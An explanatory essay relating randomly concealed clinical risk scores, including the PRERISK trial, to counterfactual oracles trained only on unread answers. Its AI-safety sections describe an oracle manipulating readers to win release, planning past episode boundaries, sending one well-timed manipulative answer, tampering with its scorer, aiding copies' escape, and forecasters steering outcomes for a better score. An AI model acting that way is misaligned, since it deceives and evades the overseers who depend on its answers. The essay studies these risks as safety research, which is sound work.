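# Randomly withheld risk scores as a model for erasure events in counterfactual oracles

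## Why acting on a prediction spoils the data that would test it

A risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will have a given adverse outcome, such as a blood clot or an emergency admission. Clinicians use the score to decide whom to treat, and the treatment changes who has the outcome, so the outcomes are no longer a fair test of the score. Some clinical trials address this problem by computing the score for every patient and hiding it, at random, from some of the clinicians. Acting on an AI's answers can spoil the test of their accuracy in the same way, so AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that would be rewarded only for the accuracy of answers that nobody read.

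Developers build a risk score by fitting a model that relates features such as age and blood pressure to outcomes in past patients' records. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QRISK3, which scores the risk of blood clots. The score may prompt a doctor to prescribe blood-pressure drugs or to see the patient more often. Many care protocols tie an action to a threshold score, and whether patients above or below it are treated depends on the treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both: cholesterol drugs go to the patients with the worst outlook, while a scarce ventilator may go to those with the best.

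When people act on a prediction and this changes the predicted outcome, the change is called a performative effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace concern about such effects to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would prompt activity that changed the outcome. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't affect the weather.

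For a patient with features x, f(x) is the probability of the outcome when clinicians decide as usual, without seeing the prediction. It includes the effects of usual treatment, because a doctor with no score still examines the patient and prescribes. When a score is in use, the risk is g(x), which depends on the score's value as well as on the patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want a score to estimate f, because a clinician deciding whether to add something to usual care needs to know what usual care alone would lead to. But once the score is in use everywhere, the hospital's records reflect only g.

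### A patient at 50% risk

In an example adapted from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient's risk is 50% without the score and 10% with a treatment that usual care would not have included. Suppose clinicians give the treatment with probability equal to the score. At a score of 0.50, half of such patients get it, so the observed risk is the average of 50% and 10%, or 30%. For any score, the observed risk is g = 0.5 − 0.4 × score.

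An analyst who now checks the model finds 50% predicted and 30% observed, and concludes that it overestimates risk. It doesn't. The score was exactly right about f, and the gap consists of the 20 patients in every hundred whom the treatment spared. If the analyst "corrects" the model by retraining it on the new outcomes, and keeps doing so, this happens:

| Round | Score in use | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
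| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Settled | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The sequence settles where the score equals the risk it produces, at 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention 30% as an illustrative resting value, but the treatment rule used here gives 36%. This figure is an average of 50% and 10%, weighted in proportions that depend on the score, so it is nobody's risk without the score.

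Patients also fare worse at the resting point, where 36 in a hundred have the outcome instead of 30. Yet the settled score does better on the usual check, because predicted and observed risk now agree. Statisticians call such a score well calibrated. In a related result, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score that is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for their decisions.

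### Naive updating

Naive updating means retraining a model on outcomes that its own earlier predictions have altered. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyzed it under generous assumptions: the disease does not change, every new model fits its data perfectly, and a higher score always brings more intervention. Retraining then leaves exactly one score unchanged. If risk responds weakly to a change in the score, successive models converge on that value, landing alternately above and below it, as in the table. If risk responds too strongly, they end up alternating between two values.

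A strict threshold is the extreme case of a steep response. Suppose clinicians treat everyone who scores above 0.30 and nobody below. The 50% patient scores 0.50 and gets the treatment, which lowers the risk to 10%. The retrained model outputs 0.10, so the treatment stops and the risk returns to 50%. The next model outputs 0.50, the treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats for as long as the model is retrained.

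Liley and colleagues regard neither outcome as desirable. Even when the scores converge, the result does not in general make the best use of a limited supply of treatment. They also found that a better modeling method can look worse. In a simulation, a crude score with two possible values differed by 0.124 on average from the risk patients would have had without the score. A logistic regression, which suits those data better, would have been off by only 0.056 if it had trained on patients whose care no score had influenced. Trained on patients whose care the crude score had influenced, it was off by 0.215. A hospital that compared the two models in use would probably keep the worse method.

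Scotland's health service has faced this problem. Its SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission within a year, and family doctors could see version 3 while the data for version 4 accumulated. If doctors had followed up high scorers more closely, the features that marked those people as high-risk would look harmless in the new training data. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes version 4, proposes showing doctors the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores. This guards against underestimates but slightly reduces accuracy. The fix is incomplete because a person whose risk had really fallen would keep the old, higher score.

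Liley and colleagues briefly suggest a more direct method, which is to compute no score for some patients in each period and fit the next model only to those patients, called a holdout set. No action prompted by a score can affect these patients' outcomes, so the new model estimates f again. If the patients are chosen at random, the arrangement resembles a clinical trial and also measures the score's effect. Patients in the holdout set lose any benefit the score would have given them, and Liley and colleagues say this needs ethical scrutiny.

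### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

The prediction for the 50% patient is self-defeating, meaning that it makes its own outcome less likely. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical alert for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. The alert fires, clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure holds, so the alert counts as a false alarm. The more effective the treatment, the less accurate the model appears, and staff may stop trusting an alert that is saving lives.

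A self-fulfilling prediction makes the outcome it predicts more likely, so its errors are harder to see. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives transplant recipients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance is above 10%. These patients go without it and die. The retrained model then puts their chance at 0%, and no mismatch between prediction and outcome appears in the data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a score can harm patients in this way while sorting high-risk from low-risk patients as well as or better than before.

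How often this happens in hospitals is uncertain, because no one sees what would have happened if doctors had not acted on the prediction. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died in hospital after resuscitation, most of them after doctors withdrew life support because the outlook seemed poor. The experts knew that every patient had died. In 913 cases, at least one expert thought that continued support would have given the patient at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive, which is a low threshold. The experts all agreed that the patient had this chance in only 227 cases.

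German data in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) suggest the opposite, at least for the gravest cases. The researchers followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. Nobody with two or more unfavorable test results within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. But doctors had seen those results, and the study left out the patients in question, those whose life support ended early. The two studies are compatible, because doctors may read the worst signs correctly and still be too gloomy about patients whose signs are less severe.

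### Randomization, positivity and proper scoring rules

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that f cannot be recovered solely from patients who had a score but whom clinicians chose not to treat. Clinicians had reasons for not treating those patients, and the reasons bear on the outcome. Comparing patients with high and low predictions fails in much the same way, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences*, because the prediction depends on the patient's features.

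Randomization removes that link. If a coin toss decides whether a clinician sees the score, the two groups of patients will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. A difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from showing the score. Gower-Winter and Krempl randomize the prediction itself and derive how many cases it takes to detect a performative effect. By their formula, detecting a drop in risk from 50% to 30% takes at least 47 cases per group, and detecting a drop from 50% to 48% takes at least about 4,800. With these minimum numbers, the test would still miss the effect about half the time.

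Randomization helps only for the kinds of cases it includes. Positivity is the requirement that every kind of case have a nonzero chance of each condition being compared, here score shown and score withheld. If a hospital always shows the score for patients over 80, it will never observe f for them, however many younger patients it randomizes. A model can extrapolate to the older group, but the hospital will have no data to check the result.

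The third tool is a proper scoring rule, which grades forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true expectation. Squared error is a common example. Under it, a forecaster who believes the risk is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, and 0.25 for saying either 10% or 50%.

That guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, a condition that *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states explicitly. The condition fails for the 50% patient. With g = 0.5 − 0.4 × score, the forecast with the smallest expected penalty is about 0.39, although the risk is 0.5 without the score and 0.34 once 0.39 is announced. This forecast has a smaller expected penalty than an accurate one because it gets a few more patients treated, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A forecaster can therefore lower its error by predicting outcomes better or by changing them,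 which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering, and the penalty alone does not distinguish between the two.

### An AI that only answers questions

Steering a little to improve a grade is a minor fault in a hospital model, but it matters more in a very capable AI. In AI safety, an oracle is a system whose designers confine it to answering questions, in the hope that this will make it easier to keep safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, object that even a perfectly confined oracle can influence people through its answers. People act on what they read, so an oracle with goals of its own could choose answers for what they would make people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the problem does not require such goals. A system built purely to be accurate may still end up selecting among several predictions, each of which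 would come true if announced.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 10%, the startup loses money and effort, and 10% proves right. If it says 90%, that proves right too. In Liley and colleagues' model, self-defeating medical scores have only one value that stays accurate after people act on it. The founder's question has at least two, and the choice between them affects the company's chance of success. In a laboratory experiment with 201 participants, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that an AI that always predicted the same one of two choices grew more accurate over time, because participants increasingly made that choice. When the AI always predicted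 the other choice, its accuracy stayed roughly level.

One response is to train a predictor on a fixed body of data, so that the effects of its answers never feed back as reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead reward the predictor only during erasure events, which are random occasions when nobody sees the answer.

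Heitzig doubts that we should want a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it, because whoever asks for the prediction will read it and so won't be in the situation it describes. This objection has force for the founder, but less for a clinician, who wants to know what would happen under usual care in order to depart from it. The clinician needs f, which can no longer be observed in the records once the score is used for every patient. Anyone who wants to retrain a risk score, or to reward an oracle for accuracy without rewarding influence, therefore has to find out what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction.

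## How a counterfactual oracle learns only from answers nobody reads

The direct way to find out what happens when nobody sees a prediction is to occasionally withhold it from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke built the counterfactual oracle on this idea, and they tried to make it work even for the worst oracle they could imagine. They assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and maximizes its reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement, which would bring it the largest reward available. An ordinary oracle in that position gives the manipulative answer. If its operators always switched it off before reading anything, and never rewarded it, it would have no reason to manipulate them or to be accurate. Rewarding it only for unread answers restores the incentive for accuracy.

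### One question from start to finish

An episode consists of one question and its answer:

1. The operators ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. They specify in advance where an automated system will look up the true value.
2. The oracle commits to an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The erasure probability, ε, is small, and the oracle must be unable to predict or influence the draw.
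4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read the answer, and they may act on it.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automated system stores it, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came. Then the episode ends.

The oracle answers before the draw, so it cannot prepare one answer for the scoring system and another for people. In a read episode, the reward is fixed before people open the answer, so nothing they do afterwards can raise it.

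The automated system must be able to score the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment and records the result when an erasure event occurs. The operators must therefore arrange the test even in episodes where nobody reads the answer, and do so without an answer from this oracle or any other.

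### The reward and the best answer

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure event, and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error, −(F − o)².

Every read episode brings a reward of zero. The expected reward is therefore ε times the expected score in unread episodes. With squared error, that expected score has two parts:

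−(variance of F given E) − (E(F|E) − o)²

E(F|E) is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. (The first E stands for "expected value" and the second for the erasure event.) An answer that nobody reads can't change the variance or E(F|E), so the oracle controls only the gap in the second part, which it closes by answering o = E(F|E). When someone reads the answer, this argument fails because the answer can change F. A forecaster could therefore do best by announcing 39% for the patient whose risk without the score was 50%.

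The factor ε multiplies the whole expected reward, so it does not affect which answer is best. In theory, an oracle has the same best answer whether its operators erase one answer in a million or half of them, though it would learn far more slowly in the first case.

Zero is an odd reward for read episodes because it is also the best possible score under squared error. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore gain by avoiding erasure, or by causing it if the scoring rule gave positive scores. These incentives don't matter if the oracle cannot influence the draw, but a designer should not take that for granted.

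The operators can ask several questions in one episode and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome together with its probability, but under plain squared error the oracle could name something impossible, give it a probability of 0%, and receive no penalty. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore use rules that reward naming a likely outcome. One such rule gives 2o − o² if the named outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't, where o is the probability the oracle states. If the outcome's true probability is p, an honest answer scores p² on average, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome.

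### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to predictions. When nobody sees the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. When the prediction is public, investors and consumers react, and the profit becomes 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6 makes 7.8. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It receives a company's identity, predicts the profit, and learns only from episodes in which nobody sees its prediction.

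The network's error went to zero on unread episodes but not on read ones. For a company with baseline b, the trained oracle answers b, and publishing that answer raises the profit to 0.7b + 0.6b, or 1.3b. The squared error is therefore 0.09b², which averages about 19 if the operators ask about every company equally often. More training cannot reduce this error, because the oracle correctly predicts the profit when nobody reads its answer, and the error compares that prediction with the profit when people do read it.

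Training on read episodes would remove the error, but the network would no longer predict the baseline. Suppose the developers again update naively, retraining the network each round on the profits that followed its last predictions. Because the predictions are now self-fulfilling, those for a company with a baseline of 20 rise from 20 to 26, then 29.6, then 31.8, and approach 35. At that limit, the prediction equals the profit it produces, so o = 0.7b + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75b. The network would then pass every accuracy check while overstating the baseline by 75%.

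Developers might be tempted to train on all the episodes together, since unread ones are scarce. If 10% of the episodes are unread, the network learns the average of the two kinds of outcome:

o = 0.1b + 0.9(0.7b + 0.6o)

This gives o = 0.73b/0.46, or about 1.59b. The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

| Share of training episodes that are unread | Prediction settles at | For a baseline of 20 |
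|---|---|---|
| 100% | b | 20 |
| 90% | 1.03b | 20.6 |
| 50% | 1.21b | 24.3 |
| 10% | 1.59b | 31.7 |
| 0% | 1.75b | 35 |

These figures are for a network that treats past outcomes as given. An oracle that minimized the pooled error while accounting for its own influence would answer about 1.44b in the 10% case, which is also wrong. To recover the baseline, the developers have to train only on the unread episodes.

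The experiment confirms that a network can learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its answers, even while its published answers change what happens when people do read them. It is a weak test of safety, because a network this small does not plan and no number it could output would get it released.

### Erasure as a way to choose training data

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design in ordinary machine learning terms. In supervised learning, developers fit a model to examples that come with a correct answer, called a label. On this reading, an erasure event means that the random draw has picked the current episode as a training example. The model must not influence the label, so its output stays in isolated storage until it is needed to compute the error. People may see the question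 and may even use it to produce the label. Training continues for as long as the model is in use, so that the model can adjust when the world changes.

Ordinary supervised learning usually relies on old cases, which go out of date and can contain accidental patterns that don't hold later. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already proposed fixing this by picking training cases at random from the live ones after the model has answered. If the model cannot predict which cases will be picked, it cannot distinguish them from the cases where people use its answer, so good behavior on the training cases should carry over to the others.

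This guarantee covers the model's answers but not their consequences. An answer that is harmless in a sealed file may do damage once somebody reads it, and the scoring system would grade it the same either way. The reward removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but it does not penalize a harmful answer produced by accident, for example by a half-trained network that is still close to guessing. Such an accident is unlikely to produce a message that needs careful wording to do harm.

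Treating erasure as data selection also suggests that it is safer to skip the update after an episode in which someone reads the answer. The reward in those episodes is zero, and a carelessly written training program might use the zeros as evidence about which answers are good.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues compared these arrangements in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), using diagrams whose arrows stand for causal influence. In supervised learning, the reward depends on the answer and on the state of the world, and no arrow runs from the answer to the world. If customers trade on a model's stock predictions, the diagram needs that arrow. A prediction that a company's stock will soon be worthless could then, if customers trust it, bankrupt the company and earn the model full reward.

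The causal diagram of the counterfactual oracle contains two copies of the world. The oracle's answer influences the actual world, but what happens there doesn't affect the reward. The reward depends on the other copy, where nobody reads the answer. If people did read the answer, that second copy is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it. Erasure events hide the answers to a few randomly chosen questions, and for those questions people can observe what happens when nobody reads the answer.

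### Erasure only inside the system's model

Operators lose an answer with each real erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a version in which they lose none. The system learns a model of the real world from observation, then builds an altered copy, the planning world, in which people who consult the oracle always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real world. The incentive to manipulate disappears as before, because answers have no effect in the planning world.

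Learning becomes harder, however, because the system has to predict what people do when the screen is blank, and its records contain no such cases. In reality, the screen always shows an answer. Holtman acknowledges this problem and notes that random erasures in the real world solve it by serving as a form of exploration. Holtman also suggests using evidence that is easier to obtain, from past occasions when people had asked about something else and so had no answer to the present question. To predict wheat prices without a forecast, the system could study weeks when everybody was asking about earthquakes.

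The weeks when nobody asked may be a poor guide, because people ask about wheat when they have reason to worry about it. Those weeks therefore probably differ from the others in ways that affect the price. The planning-world version saves answers from erasure, but its accuracy depends on extrapolating from those weeks, and only real erasures can properly check that extrapolation.

Holtman also gives a reason to want a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer, even though somebody will read it. People who ask an oracle about future dangers hope to prevent them, so they want a prediction they can keep from coming true, like the clinician who plans to depart from usual care.

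### Does the oracle care only about the current episode?

The argument for safety assumes that the oracle maximizes only its reward in the current episode. An oracle that planned ahead could answer every question with the same manipulative message. This would score badly in unread episodes, but people read the answers in most episodes, so someone would eventually act on the message, and the oracle could then secure the maximum reward from that point on. A larger ε would delay this but not prevent it.

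Armstrong replies that the designers supply the reward and can define it so that it stops at the end of the episode. If the answer will be read, the episode ends before anyone opens it, so an oracle that maximizes this reward gains nothing from what its readers do. To the complaint that this simply assumes good behavior, Armstrong responds that developers can train the oracle one episode at a time if it needs training.

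That reply is sound for a system that maximizes the reward its designers wrote down. It is less clear whether training would produce such a system, and several researchers argued about this in the comments on Wei Dai's post. Evan Hubinger pointed out that some training methods directly favor long-term planning. Population-based training, for example, can select the models that perform best across many episodes. Hubinger thought ordinary training might also produce a long-term planner, if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

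Wei Dai was more optimistic about gradient descent. This standard method makes small changes to a network to reduce its error on the current example. If the network gives up accuracy now for the sake of later episodes, its current error rises, and the next change should push it back toward accuracy. Christiano agreed that most algorithms in common use converge, at least roughly, to maximizing the reward per episode. Hubinger remained doubtful because the boundary between episodes is artificial. If a system's actions in one episode affect the next, it may naturally keep planning past the boundary.

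Random erasure is good at correcting repeated behavior but offers little protection against an act that only has to succeed once. The argument from gradient descent is strongest for a network that often sacrifices accuracy, and weaker for one that behaves well until a good opportunity arises and then sends a single manipulative answer. With ε at 10%, that answer has a 90% chance of being read, in which case no training update follows.

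Copies of the oracle pose another difficulty. After a shutdown, the operators will probably ask a nearly identical system similar questions. An oracle that valued its copies' success would have a reason to help them escape, even though its own episode was over.

The scoring system is also a physical device, and the oracle might interfere with it. Wei Dai at first thought tampering could not happen if the device only measured the distance between an answer and a label. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that this amounts to trusting a container around a system that is looking for ways to hurt you. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimize for tampering, so the risk depends on what kind of system training produces. Wei Dai came to think that the right kind would minimize its error as if it had no influence on the label, even if it had found a way to influence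 it. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and was unsure whether training could produce one.

For these reasons, Wei Dai considers it misleading to call the design safe. The post lists other unsolved problems. For example, if the oracle predicts that a hostile party will take control of its reward, it might start giving answers that suit that party.

### Newer attempts to remove a predictor's influence

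Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 is aimed at getting the benefit of erasure without hiding any answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking a predictor how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer is immediately deleted. This resembles Holtman's blank screen and has a similar weakness. If the assumption is inconsistent with the training data, the probability is undefined and any number would count as valid. Real erasure events would help because the data would then include cases where the answer was deleted.

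*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws on Armstrong and O'Rourke's work for a different training question: how likely would the event be if the predictor announced a particular number? The developers would ask this for many numbers. For the fictional companies, the predictor would have to learn the whole relationship 0.7b + 0.6o instead of just b. The paper describes evaluating these hypotheticals accurately as an open problem, and the system is still under development.

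Bengio and colleagues treat the same system formally and propose training it on a fixed body of data, but they allow the outcomes of published predictions into a larger dataset for a later run. Naive updating could return at that point. To prevent this, they have the model treat a published prediction as an outside intervention whose effects it must estimate. That is sensible, but if people read every prediction, the model still has to extrapolate to the case where they read none. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which presents the safety case as resting on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

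Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead of a single number. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the outcome with no information, which is the counterfactual oracle's answer, to the value where repeated prediction settles, which is what naive updating reaches. For a company with a baseline of 20, the range would be 20 to 35.

A different approach is to forecast the outcome separately for each action readers might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of Covid-19 cases with and without social distancing. If the forecast can affect cases only through the decision on distancing, the correct value of each forecast does not depend on what the forecaster announces.

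The forecaster can still influence which action people choose, as *Joint Scoring Rules* explains. Suppose one action leads to a good outcome 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. The second action is worse, but its outcome is easier to predict. Under the common logarithmic scoring rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69, because people will choose the first action. If the forecaster falsely reports a 20% chance of a good outcome for the first action, people will choose the second, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

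The proposed remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other, so that an easier outcome helps them all equally and none gains by steering toward it. In a toy environment, this got rid of manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than removing the incentive to manipulate. The counterfactual oracle relies on removing the incentive, so a model that had learned to manipulate elsewhere might be slow to stop.

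The closest existing practice is probably training forecasters on past events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The model's forecasts could not change events that had already happened, so every training episode was in effect one in which nobody read the answer. Part of the reward came from the rule described earlier, which gives 2o − o² for a correct answer and −o² for a wrong one. On questions about events from May to August 2025, the model matched much larger commercial models.

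This method withholds nothing from anyone, but because its training questions are not drawn at random from live cases, a model may be able to distinguish live questions from old ones. *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that a predictor trained entirely on historical data could exploit its influence once it is in use and can detect that its answers affect outcomes. The data may also deteriorate. Chandak and colleagues designed their system so that it can keep turning fresh news into training questions. If many people came to rely on its forecasts, the news would increasingly report outcomes that those forecasts had helped to cause.

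As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a large model trained with erasure events. The direct experimental evidence for the method still comes from the experiment with a network of 128 hidden units and 26 fictional companies.

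## Clinical trials that conceal a risk score at random

AI developers have not tried erasure events at scale, but hospitals have randomly withheld scores and alerts from the clinicians of thousands of patients. Most of these trials tested whether showing a score improves care. Designers of erasure events also want to know how accurate the score is when nobody acts on it. Researchers can answer both questions with one trial if they compute and store the scores that clinicians never see.

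This design is the concealed-score trial. Researchers call each randomized group an arm, so the patients with hidden scores form the concealed arm. Several related designs are also common:

| Design | What happens without the score | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed score | Software computes and stores the score, and nobody sees it | Whether showing the score helps, and how accurate it is when nobody acts on it |
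| Silent alert | Software logs the alert but does not display it | What clinicians do, unprompted, in the cases that would have set off the alert |
| Score never computed | Nobody has a score | Whether having the score helps; the outcomes can also train a new model |
| Whole clinics randomized | Any of the above, for every patient at a clinic | The same, with less risk that clinicians apply what they learn from one arm to the other |
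| Staggered introduction | Every clinic starts without the score and gets it on a randomly chosen date | Whether the score helps, once analysts allow for other changes over time |
| Display varied | There is no such group, because every clinician can see the score | Which display prompts more action |

### Concealed scores and scores never computed

Suppose doctors treat 1,000 patients without seeing a risk score. If software scored every patient at the start and stored the scores, an analyst can later compare the predictions with the outcomes. For example, if 100 patients scored about 20% and 31 of them had the outcome, that would suggest the score is too low for such patients. If nobody computed the scores, as in a holdout set, developers can still use the outcomes to train the next version of the model. But they can't measure how good the current version is, because they have no predictions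 to compare with the outcomes.

An analyst can sometimes fill this gap afterwards by running the old model on stored data. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial called REVEAL-HF, in which software estimated patients' risk of dying within a year and showed it to clinicians in one arm. The estimate used only information from the electronic health record, so an analyst with access to the records of patients in the other arm could produce the same estimate for them.

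To compute a score later, the analyst would need the data as they stood on the day of the original score. Hospital staff keep adding to a record, and a diagnosis entered a week after admission would give the later score information that the original lacked. The analyst would also have to use the original version of the model, because a version since trained on these patients would appear more accurate than it is.

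The trial had 1,590 patients in the alert arm and 1,534 in usual care, according to the medical news outlet AJMC. Showing the estimate made no detectable difference. Ahmad and colleagues found that 38.9% of patients in the alert arm died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% in usual care. They also found that clinicians' decisions did not change.

The trial does not rule out a performative effect of this score, so it does not establish that outcomes from both arms could be used for retraining. With arms of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about ±3.4 percentage points, so the trial is compatible with an effect of three points in either direction. The score's effects could also cancel out if it helped some patients and harmed others.

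### The PRERISK trial

Preeclampsia is a pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure, usually with protein in the urine, that can endanger mother and baby. Most women with the diagnosis stay in hospital until they give birth, although many never have complications. The PRERISK score predicts complications from the stage of pregnancy, the amount of protein in the urine, and the ratio of two placental proteins in the blood. *PRERISK Study* (Kluivers, Neuman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using the score could safely keep more women out of hospital.

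Five Dutch medical centers enrolled women with suspected or confirmed preeclampsia between August 2019 and April 2024. A web-based system assigned them in equal proportions to have their score revealed or concealed, which left 442 women in the revealed arm and 435 in the concealed arm.

In the revealed arm, clinicians received the score within two hours and a new one every week. The protocol called for admission if the score was 5% or higher and outpatient care if it was lower, but doctors could overrule it. In the concealed arm, the centers also took weekly blood samples, but clinicians, patients and researchers did not see the scores until the analysis. Doctors followed their usual practice of admitting women with confirmed preeclampsia and seeing most of the others as outpatients. The centers did not routinely measure the two blood proteins, so doctors in the concealed arm couldn't easily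 work out the score themselves.

| Result | Score revealed | Score concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Women with complications | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Women who spent at most one day in 20 in hospital | 23.6% | 26.3% |
| Babies small for their gestational age | 46.7% | 37.6% |
| Babies who needed help with breathing | 32.9% | 26.1% |

The score did not reduce hospitalization, and the researchers recommend against using it routinely with the 5% cutoff. The cutoff probably explains much of the failure. At the start, 538 of the 820 women with a recorded score (about two-thirds) were at or above 5%, which favored admission under the rule.

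Complications were 6% more common in the revealed arm (relative risk 1.06, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.22), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two differences among the babies were statistically significant and favored the concealed arm, but the researchers tested many secondary outcomes, and some would probably differ by chance. The arms did not differ significantly in deaths before or after birth.

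The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which leaves out patients whose care departed from the plan. It made the score look harmful, with complications in 47.8% of the revealed arm and 41.7% of the concealed arm. Under the trial's rules, the score had to pass a safety test in this analysis as well as in the main one, and it failed. But the analysis left out 83 women whom doctors had sent home despite a score of 5% or more. Those women were probably healthier than their scores suggested, so removing them left a sicker group in the revealed arm. After the researchers adjusted for confirmed preeclampsia, the relative risk fell from 1.19 to 1.05. Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if analysts include all patients in the arms they were assigned to, whatever the clinicians then did.

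The concealed arm also prevented a misleading comparison with earlier patients. When planning the trial, the researchers used earlier data from comparable patients to predict that, under usual care, 30% of women would have complications and 52.8% would spend little time in hospital. In the concealed arm, the figures were 39.5% and 26.3%. If the researchers had revealed every woman's score and compared the results with the earlier data, they might have concluded that revealing the score raised complications by more than a third and halved the share of women who spent little time in hospital.

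### What the concealed arm showed about the score's accuracy

Kluivers and colleagues then used the concealed arm to test the score, by comparing each woman's hidden score from the start of the trial with what happened to her. Similarly, an erasure event hides an oracle's answer so that it can be compared with what happens.

The first result was an area under the curve of 86.1% for complications within a week, compared with 77.7% for complications at any time in the rest of the pregnancy. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would average 50%, and a perfect ranking would reach 100%.

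The ratio of the two blood proteins alone achieved 87.3% for complications within a week, so adding the other two measurements brought no visible benefit over that period. Over the rest of the pregnancy, the ratio alone achieved 74.9%, slightly less than the combined score.

The second result was a new cutoff. The researchers had originally chosen 5% on expert advice, because few women who went on to have complications within a week scored below it. They now looked for the cutoff with the highest value of

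J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of women with complications who score at or above the cutoff, and specificity is the share of women without complications who score below it. J peaked at 0.63 with a cutoff of 14.7%, almost three times the one in use. Of the women who scored below 14.7%, 97.2% had no complications within a week.

The revealed arm could not have provided as fair a test, because the score there influenced who went into hospital.

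One reason for caution about these results is that the area under the curve depends only on how the score ranks patients. If the software doubled every score, the ranking and the 86.1% would stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. An oracle's operators would use a proper scoring rule, which penalizes such errors.

The researchers also used the same women to choose the 14.7% cutoff and to measure its performance. Such a cutoff tends to perform worse on new patients, because it partly fits chance features of the original group. And J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, though most people would consider a missed complication worse than an unnecessary admission.

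The concealed arm shows what happens under usual care, which included admitting women with confirmed preeclampsia. A woman with a hidden score of 10% may have avoided complications partly because she was in hospital, so the trial doesn't measure the risk she would face if the new cutoff sent her home. Every woman in the trial who had a complication was already in hospital when it happened, so the data provide little evidence about how such emergencies would go at home. To find out, researchers would need another trial that used the new cutoff.

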